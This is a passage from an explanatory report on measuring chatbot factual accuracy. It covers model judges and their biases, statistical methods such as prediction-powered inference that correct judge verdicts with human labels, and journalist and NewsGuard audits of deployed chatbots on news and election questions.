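A judge with the right document may need only a small part of it. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Gemini found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source, but its false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

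This is compatible with the FaStfact researchers' preference for whole web pages over search-result snippets. Kumar and colleagues selected sentences from a document they knew was the right one, whereas a search engine's snippet may leave out the relevant line. They also improved the full-source version simply by numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge missed only slightly more errors.

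Giving a model judge a reference answer can make it reject more correct sentences. When Gemini judged sentences from news summaries using the original article as evidence, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct ones. Adding a good human-written summary as a reference raised this to 70%. Two accurate summaries can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated anything missing from the reference as an error.

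The reference helped on questions with a single right answer. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 85% with background information on the question and 92% with only the reference answer. A reference is very useful for a question such as who won the Harbour Cup, but evaluators should be careful about using one model-written biography as the answer key for another.

Seeing the question can mislead a judge that has no evidence. Gemini rejected 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. It may have answered the question from memory and then rejected answers that differed from its own. But the two prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not be the only cause.

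Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before running the tests. Of the 81 they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the numerical target. Most of the detailed results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other judges.

### Verdicts that the judge can see

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied judges that can see the decision they are checking. A program decided whether entries from two databases described the same thing, and a model judge rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified that decision. The researchers then reversed the displayed decision without changing the entries. With their more detailed prompt, the rating changed by more than two points for 53% to 99% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the data.

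A large change isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge that gives a correct decision 9 out of 10 should give the opposite decision a very low rating. So the researchers also measured how often ratings moved towards the displayed label. In 12 of the 15 conditions with that prompt, this figure was within the range they expected from a judge that relies on the evidence. The clearest signs of judges following the label came from a pair of databases with nearly identical names.

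When judges could see the program's decision about whether two entries matched, they often failed to rate right decisions above wrong ones, even when told to reason from the evidence. When the same models had to make the decision themselves, without seeing the program's answer, they did very well on entries with distinctive names. Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out that this changes the task as well as hiding the program's answer, so seeing that answer may not explain the whole difference. In a separate sample of 102 pairs, the judges' ratings correlated strongly with the researchers' own (0.86 to 0.92).

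Similar names led to errors even when models saw no label. In one such case, a model wrongly matched the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* with the film series of the same name and rated its confidence at 8 out of 10. The same director was listed for both.

The study is about database entries, so its figures don't carry over directly to factual claims. But as a precaution, evaluators can easily ask a judge for its own verdict before showing it anyone else's. In the DeepFact audits, the checker already judges every claim before it disputes any labels.

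### Favouring a model's own answers

Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, model judges marked wrong answers as correct more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was largest when the judges had no reference answer or used their own. A human-written reference reduced both the difference and the overall error rate.

Favouritism or missing knowledge could explain this result. A model that has wrongly learned that the Harbour Cup took place in May will accept that date in any answer, including its own. Hiding the author's name would not prevent this error. A better test would compare the judge's verdict on its own wrong answer with its verdict on another model's answer that makes the same mistake.

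Model judges don't always favor models from their own family. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), two judges checked whether answers included certain critical pieces of information. GPT-5.6 Luna found 62% of them in answers by GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same family, while Qwen3.8 Flash found 82% in the same answers. GPT-5.6 Luna was the stricter judge of every model's answers, but the gap between the judges was largest for GPT-6 Luna. The study measured whether information was present, not whether it was true. To guard against bias, it counted an item as missing only if both judges agreed.

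### Length, order and tone

Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the length, order and tone of answers influenced model judges. Most of those studies measured which answer a judge preferred, rather than whether the judge recognised a false claim.

More recent evidence on length is mixed. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) found that judges scored short but correct explanations of investment decisions 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found only a weak link between length and scores, but no answer in that study was longer than 365 characters. In both studies, judges rated overall quality.

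*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests judges more directly on choices between two answers. It compares a judge's accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer is more elaborate with its accuracy on pairs where the right answer is more elaborate. It also swaps the order of the answers and counts how many verdicts change. Krumdick and colleagues used the same swap to correct for order effects. They ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge chose a different answer the second time.

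These effects should matter less when a judge checks one claim at a time. There is no second answer whose position could matter, and splitting a reply into short claims removes most differences in length. Order also had little effect when Ravideshik and Kejriwal shuffled the information in their database entries. In every condition, the rating dropped by more than two points for at most 8% of pairs.

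Tone can still mislead a judge that reads the whole reply. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that the passages it had been given didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range per square foot. This is only one case, and the missing passages explain the judge's failure better than the tone does, but it shows that cautious wording can hide a false statement about the evidence.

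### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Running a judge several times on the same answer is an easy check, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Tiwari asked two small models to rate 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people rated the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people, all answers | 0.275 | 0.340 |
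| Correlation with people, factual questions | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Average score above people's | 23 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more consistent judge but agreed less with people. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the result. But these are weak judges by 2026 standards, and a very small version of GPT-2 wrote all the answers. The judges also did much better on factual questions than they did overall.

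Feng and colleagues' evidence is more relevant because they used a 2026 model and measured correctness. Their yes-or-no judge's scores differed by less than 0.02 on average between two runs, but it took an average of 0.20 points off correct answers. They point out that averaging more runs reduces random variation but leaves systematic mistakes unchanged. For the same reason, the regrading check in SimpleQA Verified could find only verdicts that changed between gradings.

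*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about more elaborate consistency statistics. An evaluator needs answers with known labels to measure how accurate a judge is.

### Panels of judges

A panel of different models can correct some mistakes that one model keeps repeating, but only if its members are wrong about different claims. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with a probability of:

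0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right on 80% of claims and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on about 90%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right on 80%. If all three misjudge the same 10 claims out of every 100 and their other errors are independent, the vote is right on about 87%. Adding more judges who misjudge those same 10 claims could never raise this above 90%.

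Model judges' errors are likely to overlap on rare topics, because every judge may lack the same fact or find the same misleading page. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on seven sets of graded ratings, and on all seven the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), combining seven judges improved predictions only slightly over the best single judge, from 0.722 to 0.726 on one task and from 0.779 to 0.784 on another (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These studies cover quality ratings and preferences, respectively, so the overlap may be larger or smaller for factual errors.

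Agreement among model judges can also hide uncertainty about the right score. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners scored an answer on a Thai law exam 1, 7 and 8 points, while three models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the decisive section of the law.

Some judges make different kinds of mistakes. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of how well chatbots remember what users have told them, DeepSeek-R1 marked 21 wrong answers as correct, while a judge called POLLUX marked only two. POLLUX more often called a wrong answer "over-informative". But a panel benefits only if its members make mistakes on different answers, and these totals don't show whether these two judges did.

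*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) chooses a new panel of model judges for each text, using features such as the text's length to predict which models will judge it reliably. This could help if one model is better on medicine and another on sport, but no panel can supply a fact that none of its models has learned or can find.

When several judges disagree with a label, the label may be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared GPT-6 with a cheaper judge called JEV, partly on 240 answers from HaluEval, an older test of made-up information. A member of the research team, who couldn't see the labels or the verdicts, reviewed 26 cases in which both judges had disagreed with the label. In 24 of them, the evidence didn't support the label. Evaluators should review such cases before counting them as shared errors.

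### How often judges fail in real evaluations

The experiments measure how judges behave under conditions that researchers set up, but the effect on a real evaluation also depends on how often those conditions occur. Suppose a wrong document makes a judge reject 30 more of every 100 true claims. If the search returns a wrong document for 2% of true claims about head topics and 40% of those about tail topics, the share of true claims that the judge passes falls by 0.6 percentage points for head topics and 12 for tail topics.

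The failures can also overlap or cancel out, so adding up the effects from separate experiments would give a poor estimate of the total error.

Results from one task may not apply to another either. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared model and human verdicts on 20 data sets and found that agreement varied widely with the task, the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges. It recommends checking a model judge against human judges on the task at hand.

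An evaluator can use the same check to estimate how common each kind of failure is. If people find 50 wrong verdicts in a sample, the evaluator can rerun the judge on those claims with the correct evidence. The verdicts that become right were probably wrong because evidence was missing or misleading. For the rest, the evaluator can test other causes, for example by removing a visible label or correcting the reference answer.

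## Correcting model verdicts with a sample of human labels

An evaluator can use human verdicts on a few hundred claims to correct a score based on a model judge's verdicts on thousands. This correction can remove the bias of even a fairly poor judge, but it usually saves fewer human labels than evaluators might hope.

### How a judge shrinks the gap between head and tail

Suppose a chatbot's true factual precision is 95% on head topics and 60% on tail topics. A model judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on both, so it passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The share of claims it passes is:

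head: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.9125

tail: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65

The judge's score is too low on head topics, where most of its mistakes are rejections of true claims. It is too high on tail topics, where there are many more false claims that it can accept by mistake. As a result, the judge's scores show a gap of 26.25 points, while the real gap is 35.

The gap is multiplied by 0.75, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This number, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes true and false claims equally often.

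Judging more claims doesn't correct the judge's errors. With 2,000 claims in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap calculated from its verdicts is only 2.4 points. An evaluator would report a gap of 24 to 29 points, and the true gap would lie outside that range.

### Working backwards from sensitivity and specificity

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the sum above. If θ is the true precision and p is the share of claims the judge passes, then:

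p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For tail topics, the formula gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60, which is the true precision. It also recovers the true 95% on head topics. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to model judges and add confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the judged claims and the human-labelled sample.

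The formula divides by J, so it magnifies any error when the judge is poor and is undefined when J is 0. It can also produce impossible scores. If this judge passed 97% of a chatbot's claims, the corrected precision would be 102.7%.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge, so an evaluator might measure them once and reuse them. The labelled claims could be planted ones with known answers, which would help because a random sample of 200 head claims would contain only about ten false ones, too few to measure specificity well.

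Reusing old accuracy figures for the judge is risky, though. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the correction requires unbiased accuracy figures for the application at hand. Suppose the judge's specificity on tail topics is 0.60. It then passes 73% of tail claims, and the formula with the old figure of 0.80 estimates that 70.7% are correct. The judge passes eight percentage points more claims than the evaluator expects, and the formula divides that excess by 0.75, so the estimate is almost 11 points too high.

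*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found the same problem when comparing chatbots. On biology questions from a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of labels made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

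### Subtracting the judge's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that needs no model of how the judge makes mistakes. For a factuality score, it comes down to one subtraction:

corrected score = judge's score on the large set − judge's average error on the labelled sample

The judge's error on a claim is +1 if it passes a false claim, −1 if it rejects a true one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose people label 200 claims about rare topics, separate from the 2,000 that only the judge has labeled, and the sample turns out exactly as expected.

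| | People: true | People: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 114 | 16 | 130 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge passed 130 of the 200 claims and 120 were true, so its average error is 10 ÷ 200, or +5 points. Subtracting this from 65% gives 60%.

Each group needs its own human labels, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of true and false claims and can differ between groups even when the judge is equally good on both. On head topics, the average error is 91.25 − 95 = −3.75 points. Subtracting that from the tail score gives 68.75%, which is further from the true score than the judge's own 65%. Pooling the labels from both groups doesn't solve the problem, because subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the gap between them at 26.25 points.

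The variance of the corrected score has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ N + variance of the judge's error ÷ n

Here N is the number of claims that only the judge has read, and n is the number that people have labelled. On tail topics, the judge wrongly passes 8% of all claims and wrongly rejects 3%, so the variance of its error is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075. With 2,000 judged and 200 labelled claims:

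0.2275 ÷ 2,000 + 0.1075 ÷ 200 = 0.00065

The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.6 points. The 200 human labels alone would give √(0.24 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points. Without a judge, an evaluator would need about 370 human labels to reach 2.6 points, so using the judge saves about 170 labels. Running the judge on a million more claims would reduce the standard error only to 2.3 points, because the second part of the variance depends on the human labels.

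### How much weight to give the judge

Both corrections are versions of one formula:

human score + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − its pass rate on the labelled sample)

The human score is the share of labelled claims that people found true, and λ (lambda) sets how much the judge's verdicts can change that score. Subtracting the judge's average error is equivalent to setting λ to 1. The Rogan–Gladen formula is equivalent to setting it to 1 ÷ J when the labels come from the same group, and ignoring the judge is equivalent to setting it to 0.

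*PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data to make the variance as small as possible. The best value is:

λ = covariance of verdicts and truth ÷ ((1 + n ÷ N) × variance of verdicts)

For the tail topics, this is 0.18 ÷ (1.1 × 0.2275), or about 0.72. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

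The second column below shows each method's corrected score if the judge passes 67% of the 2,000 claims and 65% of the 200 labelled ones. The standard errors assume 2,000 judged and 200 labelled claims in each group.

| Method | Tail score | Standard error, tail | Standard error, head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | 61.4% | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
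| Subtracting the average error | 62.0% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62.7% | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |

On head topics, two of the three corrections are less precise than the human labels alone. The judge gets 5.75% of head claims wrong, while only 5% of those claims are false, so its errors add more noise than its verdicts remove. PPI++ avoids this by reducing λ to about 0.41.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this order holds generally in large samples, with PPI++ the most precise and Rogan–Gladen the least. They also built an "efficient" estimator that replaces each verdict with the estimated chance that such a claim is true. In the table of 200 claims, a pass becomes 114 ÷ 130, or 88%, and a rejection becomes 6 ÷ 70, or 9%. For yes-or-no verdicts, the estimator matches PPI++ in large samples. It has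 an advantage over PPI++ when the judge gives ratings, such as 1 to 5, because it doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal.

Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on real human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were weak. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen.

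The uncorrected verdicts were much worse in some comparisons, where their intervals never contained the true result. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an ordinary interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the model judges don't seem to have saved any human work here. The labels were votes on preference, and model judges may do better on facts.

### Why a judge rarely doubles the value of human labels

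Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, any such correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who needs 400 labels without a judge will then still need at least 200 with one.

The judge's accuracy is how often its verdicts match the truth, and the tested model's accuracy is the share of its own output that is correct. The theorem applies when the judge's accuracy is at least 50% and no higher than the tested model's. It covers yes-or-no verdicts, random samples and corrections that are right on average.

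In the running example, the condition holds on head topics, where the judge labels 94.25% of claims correctly and 95% of the chatbot's claims are correct, but not on tail topics, where the judge labels 89% correctly and 60% of the chatbot's claims are correct.

The proof first shows that no unbiased correction has lower variance than the one with the best choice of λ. With unlimited judged claims, that variance is 1 − r² times the variance of the score from human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Each human label is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − r²) labels used without the judge. The rest of the proof shows that r² can't exceed one half.

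A simple way to see this uses the efficient estimator's probabilities. If a claim with a given verdict is true with probability m, the verdict leaves a variance of m(1 − m). Someone who guessed "true" with probability m would be wrong with probability 2m(1 − m), so the leftover variance is half of that guesser's error rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, the guesser isn't either. When a share b of the model's claims is true, the guesser is therefore wrong at least 1 − b of the time. The leftover variance is at least (1 − b) ÷ 2, and the variance before any verdict was b(1 − b), so:

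share of variance left ≥ ((1 − b) ÷ 2) ÷ (b(1 − b)) = 1 ÷ (2b) ≥ ½

In other words, the judge's mistakes are at least as common as false claims. The limit is nearly reached if 99% of claims are true and the judge rejects every false claim plus an equal number of true ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, and a human label is worth 1.98.

| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts that are right | 94.25% | 89% |
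| Chatbot's claims that are true | 95% | 60% |
| True claims among those the judge rejects | 54% | 9% |
| Most that one human label can be worth | 1.5 labels | 2.5 labels |

This judge therefore helps most on tail topics, where the chatbot makes many mistakes and a rejection is usually right. A judge with poor evidence helps much less. In the discussion of rare topics, the invented judge that worked from memory had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 43%. When half of the claims are true, it is right about two thirds of the time, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. Even so, each human label combined with its verdicts would be worth at most 1.16 labels used alone.

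Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings in human labels with real models, all from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a human label combined with model verdicts was worth less than two human labels alone, and often far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged open-ended chats, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. In the earlier studies of prediction-powered inference that they reviewed, a label was rarely worth more than 1.5.

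Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved slightly more human labels. Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. Fact-checking may be such a case if the chatbot answers closed-book and the judge has the right page, though the judge is less likely to have that page for a rare topic.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

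With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore allow only judge error rates within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. Within that limit, their method looks for the chatbot error rate and judge error rates that together best explain all the data.

This method accepts a small bias in return for less variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating the rates separately for claims the judge was more and less confident about lowered it by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the variance of a score is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels.

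A bad range for the judge's error rates causes a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when the chatbot is rarely wrong, the main danger is misjudging how often the judge rejects true claims. On head topics with 95% precision, a small mistake in sensitivity would bias the score 19 times as much as the same mistake in specificity. Their proofs assume that the evaluator fixes the error rates in advance, so they don't fully cover ranges estimated from the same human labels.

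Xu and Sun (2026) argue in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that gains from PPI++ are often small because good and bad verdicts offset each other, so they use only the judge's informative verdicts. On rare topics, an evaluator could use only verdicts for which the search found a relevant page. The correction stays unbiased as long as the same rule applies to labelled and unlabelled claims, and the human labels provide the rest of the information.

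### Testing whether a chatbot is good enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a chatbot meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that limits the risk of approving a chatbot that falls short.

Suppose the standard for tail topics is a precision above 55%, which means an error rate below 45%. At exactly 45%, a judge that rejects 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones would reject 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 38.75% of all claims. The test sets the passing threshold lower than this to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. With 2,000 judged claims, 200 labelled claims and a 5% risk of wrong approval, the threshold is 34.6%. The judge rejects 35% of the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot narrowly fails, although its real precision is 60%.

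The model would pass under PPI++, which gives an estimate of 60% with a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 56%. This fits Feng and colleagues' experiments, in which methods based on prediction-powered inference usually detected good models more often. They chose their design because it shows how the judge's two error rates affect the result, which helps in choosing a judge.

They also derived a condition for when the judge is worth using in their test. In the running example, it is worth using for the 55% standard on tail topics. For the 92% standard on head topics, the 200 human labels alone would give a stronger test.

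A version of the test that was given the judge's true error rates outperformed every practical method in their experiments, so better estimates of those rates would be valuable. The 5% limit is also approximate because it relies on a normal distribution, which may be inaccurate when the labelled sample contains only a few errors.

### Choosing which claims people label

The simplest plan is to draw claims at random within each topic group. An evaluator who wants one combined score must also decide how to split the labels between groups. Survey statisticians give more labels to groups that are larger or more uncertain. In the example, with equal weight on head and tail topics, 400 labels and PPI++, the best split is about 145 head claims and 255 tail claims. An evaluator who mainly cares about the tail score should label even more tail claims.

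People could label the claims on which the judge is least confident, which *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) calls "low confidence sampling" and contrasts with random sampling. This finds more of the judge's mistakes, which is useful for improving the judge, but the sample no longer represents all the claims. If the judge's average error on these low-confidence claims were +15 points, subtracting it from the whole tail score would give 50% instead of 60%.

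Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced, avoids this by giving every claim some chance of selection and weighting each labelled claim by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the judge is confident about 1,600 of 2,000 claims and unsure about 400. An evaluator could label 5% of the confident group and 30% of the unsure group, for about 200 labels. Each labelled claim then represents 20 claims in the confident group and about 3.3 in the unsure group.

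This works well if the judge's mistakes are concentrated among the claims it is unsure about. If it is often confidently wrong, each such mistake in the sample moves the score by one percentage point (20 out of 2,000), so the result depends heavily on how many the sample happens to include. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals, and it proposes a version of the method designed to withstand them. The risk is serious on rare topics, where a judge may find a page about the wrong tournament and have no reason to doubt it.

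*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to predict which labels would be most informative. The second model can be much smaller than the tested one. In the experiments, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 helped choose test items for the 70-billion-parameter version. The tasks were text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so the results may not hold for checking facts.

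### What the corrections assume

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they correct the score towards the labelers' judgments. If 60% of the tail claims are true but people reject a tenth of those because they can't find a source, every method will converge on 54%, however many labels the evaluator collects. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies a similar mix of human and model checking, lists errors in human labels and changes in the data among the things it doesn't fully model.

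The labelled claims must also be a random sample of the claims being scored. An evaluator can accidentally break this rule, for example by dropping claims that people couldn't decide. Suppose people settle 180 of 200 tail claims and find 108 of them true. That is 60% of the settled claims, but the true share of all 200 could be anywhere from 54% to 64%, depending on the other 20. An evaluator should report this range or have people search longer.

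The standard errors above also assume independent claims, so they are too small when many of the claims share a topic.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that an evaluator who changes the judge can reuse the human labels by running the new judge on the same claims. A new chatbot makes different claims, so prediction-powered inference generally needs a new human sample for it.

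## Audits of deployed chatbots on news and elections

An audit of a deployed chatbot tests the product the public uses, including its search tool, its hidden instructions and any safeguards the company has added. Many of these audits use questions about news or elections, so the answers depend heavily on which web pages the model finds and chooses, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet*.

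### Journalists as judges of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits with human judges, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers chose the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants better access to this material than usual but also more opportunities to misquote it.

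271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts on the day it was written. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked every significant issue, which could remove false alarms but wasn't designed to find missed errors. The published method doesn't mention two journalists rating the same answer independently, so there is no kappa to compare with those of other judges.

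The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The table's last column, calculated from the report's counts, includes factual errors but not misquotation.

| Assistant, mid-2025 | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

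Gemini had significant issues far more often than the other three assistants, but it made the fewest significant factual errors. Its main fault was poor sourcing, which includes giving no sources or citing ones that don't support the answer. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, in 18% to 22% of its answers. The journalists rated about half of all answers completely accurate.

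Outdated information was one of the most common errors. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates, much as search-enabled models did in the experiments with outdated documents.

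The audit probably understates how hard breaking news is for chatbots, because the organisers had to finalise the questions well in advance. The 2,709 answers also cover only 30 questions, each asked about 90 times, so the results are much more reliable for those questions than for news in general.

The judges were journalists whose employers had a stake in the result. The report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents a journalist from favouring one of them, but the journalist could still be strict with all four.

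### Changes between two rounds

The BBC had run a similar test on the same four assistants in December 2024. Among answers that BBC journalists judged, the share with a significant issue of any kind fell between the two tests from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%.

If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the second change would be:

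1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 362 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 237) = 0.073

The six-point improvement in accuracy could therefore be chance, but the 14-point overall improvement is less likely to be. The rounds also used different questions, and the first tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second tested free ones.

By the time the report came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's free default. The EBU and BBC don't seem to have repeated the study in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures, which describe products that have since changed.

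### NewsGuard's questions about false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, chooses much harder questions. It picks false claims that are circulating and presents each to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. A chatbot fails if it repeats the claim.

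Ten leading chatbots failed 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Over the same period, as the EBU and BBC report notes, the share of questions that the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the failure rate was:

2024: 18 ÷ (100 − 31) = 26%

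2025: 35 ÷ 100 = 35%

The failure rate nearly doubled across all questions but rose by only about a third among the questions the chatbots answered. If all the other answers rejected the false claim, the success rate also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots improved therefore depends on how an evaluator weighs abstentions, as does the closed-book comparison of GPT-5 and o3.

Every question concerns a false claim, so the test measures how well chatbots reject false claims but not whether they accept true ones. A chatbot that dismissed all news as false would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show how often chatbots are wrong about ordinary news.

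In August 2026, NewsGuard also worked with the US broadcaster NPR to test six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly rejected the falsehoods and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still rejected the falsehoods more than half the time. Chatbots may have improved since 2025, but the two tests can't establish that because they covered different claims and products.

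### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The consultancy Dewey Digital asked questions about 63 close races for Congress and governor, taking the exact wording from common Google autocomplete suggestions.

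The nonprofit had collected 151,872 answers by late October, according to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The error rates come from an October sample. The announcement doesn't include the sample's size or the identity of its judges, but the nonprofit planned to publish its full method after the election.

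In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, had mistakes serious enough to mislead someone trying to vote, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

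If each product answered the same number of questions, the four Google and Perplexity products must have averaged about 7%:

(7 × 13.9 − 33.3 − 25 − 10) ÷ 4 = 7.3

The overall 13.9% is therefore a poor guide to any one of the seven.

On questions asked in both Spanish and English in three states, the products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English. Error rates alone would not show this gap.

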